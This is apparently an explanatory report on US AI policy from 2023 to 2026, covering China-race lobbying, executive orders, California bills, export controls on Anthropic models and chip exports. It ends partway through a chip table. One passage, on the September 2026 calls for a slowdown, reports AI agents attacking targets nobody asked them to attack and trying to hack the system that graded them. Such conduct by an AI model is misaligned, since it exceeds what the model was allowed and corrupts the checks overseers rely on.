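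| Company | What it wanted in order to stay ahead of China | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Few limits on technologies such as facial recognition | Freedom from new rules |
| Scale AI | A bigger military budget for AI | Defense contracts, including one worth $249 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data center construction, more AI in government, looser copyright rules | Computing power, a large customer and cheaper training data |
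| Nvidia | Freer exports of chips | Sales |
| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |

OpenAI submitted its requests to the White House while officials were preparing the AI Action Plan. It brought China into every one of its policy proposals, including those on copyright. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission.

Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The next day he ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that began "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

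Other campaigns addressed voters. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website that warned Californians that SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill, would help China. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China a chance to pull ahead. After Sanders invited Chinese scientists to the Capitol, Kelly said that Chinese propagandists wanted Americans to stop building data centers and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". This argument uses competition with China to counter concerns about AI risk, by making anyone who asks for caution appear to be helping China.

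In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the group's main donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together.

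Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, told Transformer there was "an open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

### Who promotes the risk

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI also have money and influence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It funded the think tanks RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies during Joe Biden's presidency. It also pays for much of Transformer's journalism, so the best-documented account of how companies promoted the idea of a race with China comes from a publication with a funder on the other side of the debate.

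These groups did more than oppose framing AI governance as competition with China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, in 2021 and 2022, a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI "morphed into a focus on China in particular". Policymakers feared that an authoritarian government would misuse AI and would gain a strategic advantage if it reached AGI first. Chip controls followed in October 2022.

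In the 2026 elections, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which wants binding rules for the leading AI companies. Groups in its network supported candidates from both parties. By 6 November, according to Gage, super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million for or against candidates. Groups that wanted more safety rules spent $44.4 million of that, and groups that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million. These totals exclude lobbying and general advertising, so they don't show which side spent more overall. They do show that the risk side, once a handful of academics, could now match its opponents' spending on candidates.

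Some of the $44.4 million came from people with a different complaint. Gage calls them AI populists, and they include teachers' unions and some employees of AI companies. They think the problem is who controls AI, and they want to make the industry's money "politically toxic". A candidate could side with them without believing that AI might escape human control or caring who leads the AI race.

### Interest and sincerity

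Almost everyone who makes either argument stands to gain from it. That's a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that they are insincere. Aschenbrenner started his hedge fund after predicting an enormous AI boom, which he would have had reason to do whether he believed the prediction or had invented it to attract investors. Interests can also follow from beliefs. Researchers who feared where AI was heading left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and they now own shares in a company that profits when customers value caution.

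To show insincerity, a critic needs more evidence, such as a private statement that contradicts the public one, or conduct that makes no sense if the speaker believes what he says. Two years before Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors, he jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. He may have changed his mind about China, but the timing also fits someone who no longer expected to gain from courting its government and saw a benefit in warning about its companies.

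A story about Altman is stronger evidence than a list of donations because, unlike the list, it bears on sincerity. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". That is one official's opinion, reported secondhand, and Altman may have believed a false rumor.

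Export controls may work even if the people arguing for them are insincere, so it is usually more useful to criticize the argument itself. Amodei, for example, fears Chinese leadership in AI because China is an authoritarian surveillance state. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* replies that authoritarian rule is an "internal characteristic" and doesn't by itself make a country a threat to others, an objection that doesn't depend on whether Amodei means what he says.

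### September 2026

In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began asking for restraint, and politicians who had talked for years about racing China had to respond.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network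 of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators checking that they did. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators from groups such as METR the kind of access employees have. Banks already work with embedded supervisors in a similar way.

Amodei had thought earlier proposals for a pause "made little sense". He wrote that the models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and compared studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

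The essay appeared at 10 a.m. on Saturday, 12 September. An hour later Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said "the details need working through". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported this sequence and asked what the four men had agreed to. All four had endorsed a slower pace, but they had not settled what "slow" meant.

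Not everyone in the industry joined them. The following Tuesday, Amodei repeated his case at a conference in San Francisco. At the same conference, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies need to develop quickly, told developers to "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026, citing the Guardian).

#### Motives for slowing down

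Skeptics could point to many motives. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were demanding action, including Sanders, who wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that voluntary restraint might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown, provided its rivals slow down too. Amodei himself said that coordinated pacing could spare companies from "sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, even if every executive were honest.

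Some evidence suggests sincerity. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which meant putting off a very large sum of money. But companies delay stock offerings for many reasons, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, had helped fund a super PAC that campaigned for light regulation. His funding makes it hard to say what OpenAI as a company wanted, though it doesn't show that Altman was a hypocrite, since the two men may disagree.

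#### The president and his adviser

On Sunday, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He accepted that "we can put guardrails" on AI but didn't say which ones, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

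If the dangers won't happen, America has nothing to gain by giving up any of its lead. Amodei also wanted America to stay ahead during any slowdown, so the two men agreed about China more than their statements suggested. They mainly disagreed about whether AI is dangerous, and repeating that "whoever wins AI wins" doesn't settle that question.

David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a White House science council, wrote that if the companies feared superintelligence, they could simply "agree not to build it". If they refused, he would conclude that they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. He told CBS that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)).

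*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks opposed any suspension of antitrust law, which he said would let the companies "form a cartel". He also opposed a government approval process because he thought the companies already faced discipline from market pressure and product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

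Sacks was right that a company doesn't need a law to delay its next model if it thinks the model is too dangerous. But a company that slows down alone may lose the market to a less careful rival, which is why Amodei wanted the companies to slow down together. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would need the government's support. Sacks was telling the companies to agree while opposing the legal protection that an agreement might require. Product liability is also limited, because the worst disasters could cost far more than any company can pay.

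His advice was also hard to reconcile with his own warnings about China. He spent that Saturday promoting the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. If the argument is right, they would catch up whether American companies slowed down by choice or by law.

#### A split in both parties

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", and also feared losing America's edge over China. He proposed a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies, and rejected an emergency moratorium.

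Other Republicans went further. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who was running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). He said this although a group that favored the AI industry spent about $1 million supporting his campaign. Josh Hawley was investigating the "existential risk" of AI. He and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their joint AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a narrower bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

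Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed on what to do. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, called for "decisive action" to slow AI development but offered no specific plan. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a special committee with the power to demand evidence. Barack Obama advised his party to campaign on AI and talked about safety, children and lost jobs.

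Basu described a "staggering divide" between an enthusiastic president and conflicted Democrats. That description fits Trump, but Republicans were less united than it implies. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) found Sanders, the socialist senator, and Bannon, Trump's former strategist, on the same side of a growing backlash against AI. Some of the anger was about data centers rather than AI escaping human control. Voters in both parties blamed the centers for higher electricity bills and the loss of farmland and water.

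Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over fears about AI, was one of the few people in this dispute who treated China mainly as a possible partner. He hoped that Chinese developers would reach the same conclusions and accept a "mutual slowing". Otherwise, he said, the United States would still be racing China even if American companies slowed down, "which could be equally dangerous".

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI's role in building its successors. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. They can check whether a company has slowed down but can't force it to. He supported safety talks with China but wanted to keep the limits on chip exports. He still rejected a pause, partly because he thought AI could be built safely and partly because "we must not allow authoritarian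 states to build AI first".

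## What the United States decided about rules for AI developers

American rules for AI developers changed direction several times between October 2023 and December 2026. President Biden required companies to report their safety tests. President Trump cancelled that requirement, then asked the same companies to show the government their most capable models before release. California's governor vetoed one safety bill and signed another. Congress passed no general law on frontier AI, though the House voted to suspend most existing state AI laws.

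If framing drives policy, decisions should change when the arguments change. Even a few cases can count against this idea, because if politicians make the same argument before two decisions that turn out differently, something else must have caused the difference. It is much harder to show that an argument influenced a decision, because nobody can rerun the decision without it.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

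Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Its main rule for developers required companies to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10^26 calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. No company was then known to have used that many calculations. Biden justified the order mainly by the risks of AI, but he also wrote that responsible innovation would help the United States lead in AI. He based the safety requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense.

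Trump had campaigned on repealing the order and did so on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. A note in the US Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, shows which order he used. Many summaries, including one by the OECD (2026), mistakenly credit the repeal to a different order, 14179, which he issued three days later.

*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump's executive order 14179, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told officials to write an action plan within 180 days and to identify actions taken under Biden's order that obstructed this policy, so that agencies could suspend or undo them. The order put no new duties on developers and did not mention China. The problems Trump named were AI with "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and barriers to innovation.

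The OECD fairly describes this as a turn from managing risk to promoting competition, but the presidency changed hands at the same time. The new president, a Republican who disliked regulation and had promised voters a repeal, would probably have cancelled Biden's order even if China had no AI industry.

### California's two bills

In August 2024, California's legislators passed SB 1047, a safety bill that opponents said would help China. The bill would have required developers to have a "kill switch" for systems that went rogue, and could have made them liable for harm their models caused, according to Michigan Public (2024). Any company that spent more than $100 million on training a model would also have had to publish a safety plan and follow it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents, and Anthropic and Elon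 Musk as cautious supporters.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) never mentions China. He mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that a large model would face strict standards even when people used it for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and he worried about harm to innovation. The broadcaster Michigan Public set the veto against "the global AI race", but Newsom's message refers only to a race to regulate AI.

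In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote that he didn't believe Newsom had vetoed it for being too narrow. He pointed out that only weeks earlier the governor had warned about a "chilling effect" on the industry, which is a complaint about too much regulation. Mowshowitz thought Newsom was worried about business, had given in to lobbyists, or was thinking about a run for president.

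Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they follow national and international standards and industry best practices. Developers and the public can report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office through a new channel. The law protects employees who reveal major dangers, and the state attorney general can seek fines from companies that break it.

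SB 53 also applies only to the biggest developers, which makes Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 look even weaker. It places a lighter burden on them than SB 1047 would have, because it doesn't require a kill switch or create new liability for harm. It also followed a report from experts whom Newsom had asked for advice.

The official announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), also doesn't mention China. It gives public safety, growth and federal inaction as the reasons for the law. It includes a remark by Newsom's expert advisers about keeping America "at the forefront of technology", but the rivals it names are Texas and New York, which had 8.8 and 5.8 percent of American AI job postings, compared with California's 15.7 percent.

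A governor who wants to keep AI companies in his state has reason to veto a bill that burdens them heavily and sign one that burdens them less, which explains both decisions without any concern about China. The campaign about China may have added to the pressure on him in 2024, but neither document provides evidence that it did.

### The fight over state laws

Lima-Strong (2025) noted in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that SB 53 could become a template for other states. A federal law pre-empting such state laws could prevent this, and Republicans had already tried to pass one. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years.

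Senate rules keep most provisions that don't affect the budget out of budget bills, so Ted Cruz made the moratorium a condition for funding. States would have to suspend their AI laws to get a share of a new fund. Cruz and the Trump administration argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

Their opponents talked about children, musicians and the rights of states, and said little about China or AI escaping human control. Marsha Blackburn represents Tennessee, which has a law against using AI to copy singers' voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the clause with Cruz that had exceptions for child safety and for artists, then decided the exceptions were too weak and moved to delete the clause. Many state attorneys general and Republican governors also wanted it removed.

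The Senate deleted it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

The margin overstates the opposition. Cruz voted to delete the clause because he had nothing to gain from losing alone once his deal with Blackburn collapsed. The vote shows that appeals to the race with China were not enough to keep a Republican majority together over concerns about child protection and federalism, even with the administration's support, but it doesn't show that 99 senators put safety ahead of that race.

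Trump repeated the argument that November, writing that China would easily catch up unless Congress set one federal standard. Republican leaders tried to put pre-emption into the annual defense bill and failed again.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that America was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. He also accused states of regulating beyond their borders and said that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

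An executive order can't normally cancel a state law, so Trump used indirect methods:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money.
- Two federal agencies had to consider whether existing powers could override some state rules.
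- Trump's advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would pre-empt conflicting state laws.

The first exception listed in the order barred the draft law from overriding state laws on child safety. Blackburn and her allies had apparently changed the content of the decision, although they no longer controlled it.

Supporters made the same argument about winning the race in July and December. They needed 50 senators to accept it in July but only the president in December, and he already agreed.

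### The order that Trump postponed

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*). Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the industry and other White House officials pushed back.

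Officials then drafted a much milder order. Most of it was about protecting the government's own computers. It also invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation would be voluntary, and the drafters added a sentence ruling out any compulsory license.

The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the executive order on 21 May. It cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning without telling other officials. He passed on industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies down and give China the lead. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive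 Order* (Lennett, 2026) adds that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied against the draft.

Trump's public explanation matched the argument Sacks reportedly made. He said America was "leading China" and that he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) also quotes his fear that the order "could have been a blocker".

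Trump's own side disagreed about it. Bessent reportedly wanted him to sign. A few days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in his movement had asked for compulsory testing of advanced models, a far stronger measure.

On 2 June, 12 days after the cancellation, Trump signed a nearly identical order. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) noted that there was no public ceremony. Companies could now give the government up to 30 days of access instead of 90. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

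The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is narrower than much of the commentary on it suggests. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. A model that was bad at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would not qualify. Trump kept the phrase "global AI dominance" and the claim that America leads because it refuses to burden its companies.

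People disagreed about how much Trump's new AI executive order changed his position. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw it as a major reversal. CSIS considered it a timid step that showed opponents of regulation were still in charge. Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute expected officials to use it to control much more than security.

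On paper, CSIS was right, since Biden's order required companies to report and Trump's allowed them to decline. But Trump, who had cancelled one review of frontier models, had now created another while still describing the race in the same words. Bankers' and the Treasury's fear of Mythos, a model that already existed, explains the new review better than any change in his argument.

The argument about China may have influenced the details. China was then about three to six months behind, so a 90-day wait would have used up much of the American lead, and a 30-day wait far less. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accepted that a 90-day wait had "a real cost in a fast-moving race". But a company can keep working on its next model while officials test the last one, so a delay in release would lose it customers before it slowed its research.

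### An export control on an American product

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of a more restricted model, Mythos 5, on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. By Friday night, everyone, including Americans, was losing access to it.

*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), Politico's account, relies on anonymous officials. The administration had asked Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, for its opinion. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people might be able to get around Fable's safeguards. Senior officials, including Bessent and the president's chief of staff, met to discuss the problem and spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Dario Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily. When that failed, the Commerce Department turned to export controls.

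Its letter of 12 June told Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everybody. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, adds that officials lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. Addington (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*, reported that Fable was available to the public again on 1 July.

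Export controls normally keep technology away from a rival, but here they made a company fix a product. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, then relented when it improved the safeguards. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the controls on the company's response to concerns about vulnerabilities. All of this fits a safety purpose, but safety overlaps with the aim of competing with China, because a model that helps hackers also helps Chinese hackers.

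The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) raises the possibility that the action against Mythos was retaliation against Anthropic. The Defense Department had been fighting the company in court since February and wanted to label it a "supply chain risk". The center is a progressive think tank critical of Trump, but it accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

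Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, discussed the "unprecedented" use of export controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) saw the episode as further evidence that the country needed a more stable system of regulation. The administration had promised the industry fewer rules and had no ordinary procedure for withdrawing a dangerous model, so it used export controls.

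#### How voluntary was the new system?

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to release it to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Critics on both sides concluded that America now had a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to replace it with public rules and review by the courts. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank closer to the administration, had reached much the same diagnosis by 26 June.

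They have a good case. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. But the evidence covers only two companies in one summer, and a few weeks' delay is milder than what most licensing systems impose.

Officials finished the details of the voluntary framework in early August and kept them secret. In October, Adam Conner still couldn't establish in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered or who had seen it. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so both sources are one person's analysis. Meanwhile, another draft order, for an industry body that would regulate its own members, had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

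The administration did not describe any of this as regulation, though it was the largest federal intervention in AI development as of the summer of 2026. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a White House statement that the administration was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

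### Two bills and a set of promises

When the heads of the AI companies called for a slower pace that September, Congress had two very different proposals in front of it.

The testing bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would let companies keep building while they checked their models for catastrophic risks. The bill was therefore compatible with an American lead in AI, and a leader of the president's party could support it. But it faced an impasse by 11 September, according to a Politico report that Basu cites.

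Sanders and Greg Casar based their case for a ban on superintelligence almost entirely on AI's risks. A ban would give up the American lead in AI unless China accepted one too, so the usual objection about China applies fully. That objection applies only weakly to the Thune–Klobuchar testing bill, which might take up some of companies' staff time. If the objection were what kept Congress from acting, the testing bill should have moved quickly.

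Neither proposal had become law by early December. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until members passed safeguards. Speaker Mike Johnson replied on NBC that he would call the House back "if we had the solution". Basu pointed to a simpler obstacle, the president's veto.

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also expected no significant safety law before a major incident. Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is confusing because Trump told federal agencies the same day to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). At the time, he opposed a ban on superintelligence in the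 usual sense.

Deadlines were added to the accord in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

In mid-September Trump dismissed the warnings as talk of things that wouldn't happen, but by the end of the month he was asking companies to guard against them. He still talked about the race and had not accepted a slowdown, which auditors don't impose. The companies' own wishes probably mattered more than his shift. Anthropic had already offered to let in outside evaluators, and a voluntary accord suited firms that feared harsher rules from Congress.

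### Did the arguments decide anything?

The competition argument was prominent in five of these decisions, and the people who made it had mixed success.

| Decision | Who decided | Who invoked the race | Did they get their way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, September 2024 | Governor of California | Opponents of the bill | Yes, but he gave other reasons |
| Moratorium on state laws, July 2025 | Senate | Supporters | No |
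| Order against state laws, December 2025 | President | Supporters | Yes, with an exception for child safety |
| Draft order on early access, May 2026 | President | Opponents | Yes, for 12 days |
| Signed order on early access, June 2026 | President | Opponents | Only in part: 30 days instead of 90 |

Given its record, the argument about competition with China can't settle a decision by itself. It worked best when the person deciding already disliked regulation, and worst against concerns about children's safety and states' rights, which matter to many Republicans as much as China does.

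Industry pressure fits several of the results as well as framing does, and the two are hard to separate because companies supplied much of the talk about China. But the companies split over SB 1047, so the industry had no shared position in 2024. General industry pressure also doesn't explain why officials forced one AI company to withdraw its best product.

The strongest evidence that the China framing affected the decision comes from 21 May 2026, when Trump gave Sacks's reported argument as his own reason within hours of their call. The timing is hard to dismiss, but one of the people who described the decision to reporters said that Trump "just hates regulation". If that was the real reason, China was only a more presentable explanation, and Sacks could have won with a different argument.

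The argument about risk has also had mixed results. Politicians acted on specific dangers from software that could break into banks and chatbots that could hurt children, but the fear that people might lose control of AI produced no binding federal rule in these three years. California's SB 53 comes closest to an exception because it aims to limit catastrophic risks from frontier models, but it mostly requires companies to describe their precautions.

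These cases probably understate the effect of arguments about China, because people use them mainly to stop proposals. If a sponsor quietly dropped a bill because colleagues warned him about China, there would be no vote, veto or order to study. A comparison of many similar state bills, some of which faced a campaign about China and some of which didn't, would provide better evidence, as would records of what officials said in private.

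### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The president and his argument about China stay the same, so if Congress passes a strong safety law in 2027, it probably won't be because that argument changed.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has called for a pause and wants a joint committee of both houses on AI safety, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. In the House, the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with the Republican Nathaniel Moran to deal with the dangers of advanced AI and keep the United States competitive. Whitesides calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice". Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026)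 describes these plans and the familiar objection that a pause would help China.

Amodei still opposes a pause by democracies alone, but he has said he would be open to a verifiable pause that was "truly global" and included China, though he thinks there is little chance of one.

Nuala O'Connor, a specialist in technology governance, told Newsweek it was unclear whether the federal government could legally order an industry-wide pause. She expected Congress to target particular harms, perhaps through independent testing and public safety reports. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, expected less. He said technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the campaigns of the legislators who vote on those laws.

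Any bill that does pass will need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

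## What the United States decided about chip exports and talks with Beijing

A government can limit who gets advanced chips, though it can do little to stop people from copying an AI model. Developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips at once, in data centers that are hard to hide. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the only machines that can print the finest circuits.

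Chips matter to people who want to beat China because computing power is the part of China's AI industry that Washington can most easily restrict. They also matter to people who want to prevent disasters, because the need for chips limits how many organizations can build the most dangerous systems, and because inspectors could count chips to check that a country was keeping a treaty.

But politicians who agree on beating China disagree about whether to sell it chips.

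### Deny China the chips, or sell them?

Supporters of denying China advanced chips argue that a company with fewer chips trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer customers. They include Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Some of their best evidence comes from China, where Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. Smuggling also supports their case, since Chinese buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers if they could get equally good chips at home.

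Supporters of selling American chips to China argue that China will build a rival chip industry faster if it cannot buy American ones. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, CUDA, and switching to another company's chips takes time and money. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia, American companies earn the revenue and spend it on developing better chips, while Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, has fewer customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks and Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang have made similar arguments. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years.

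That decline is good evidence that controls push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, but not that sales would keep them loyal to American ones. When Washington allowed sales of one Nvidia chip to resume in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible backdoors and discouraged firms from buying it. Beijing can see that depending on American chips gives Washington power over it, so it has a strong reason to buy them only until it can replace them. In the meantime, Chinese companies would use those chips to train better models.

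The evidence for denying China chips is also incomplete. DeepSeek built R1 despite the controls, and in April 2026 Chinese models were only about three to six months behind American ones. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can measure that.

The value of restricting chip exports depends largely on how quickly China can make good chips in large numbers. If that takes many years, Chinese companies can't replace most of the chips they are denied. If it takes two, American companies lose their Chinese customers and the restrictions delay China only briefly. China's speed depends partly on whether it can buy foreign chipmaking machines. The two camps could agree on restricting those machines, because someone who wants China to depend on American chips should also want to keep it from buying the equipment to make its own.

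### From the first limits to the H200

A year after imposing its October 2022 controls, the Biden administration tightened them to close the H800 loophole and adopted a new measure, total processing performance. This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200, for example, can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 15,832. The main limit was 4,800, with lower limits for chips with high performance for their area.

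| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Rule for China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Officials review each license |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | Officials review each license |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 36,000 | 8.0 | Not for sale |

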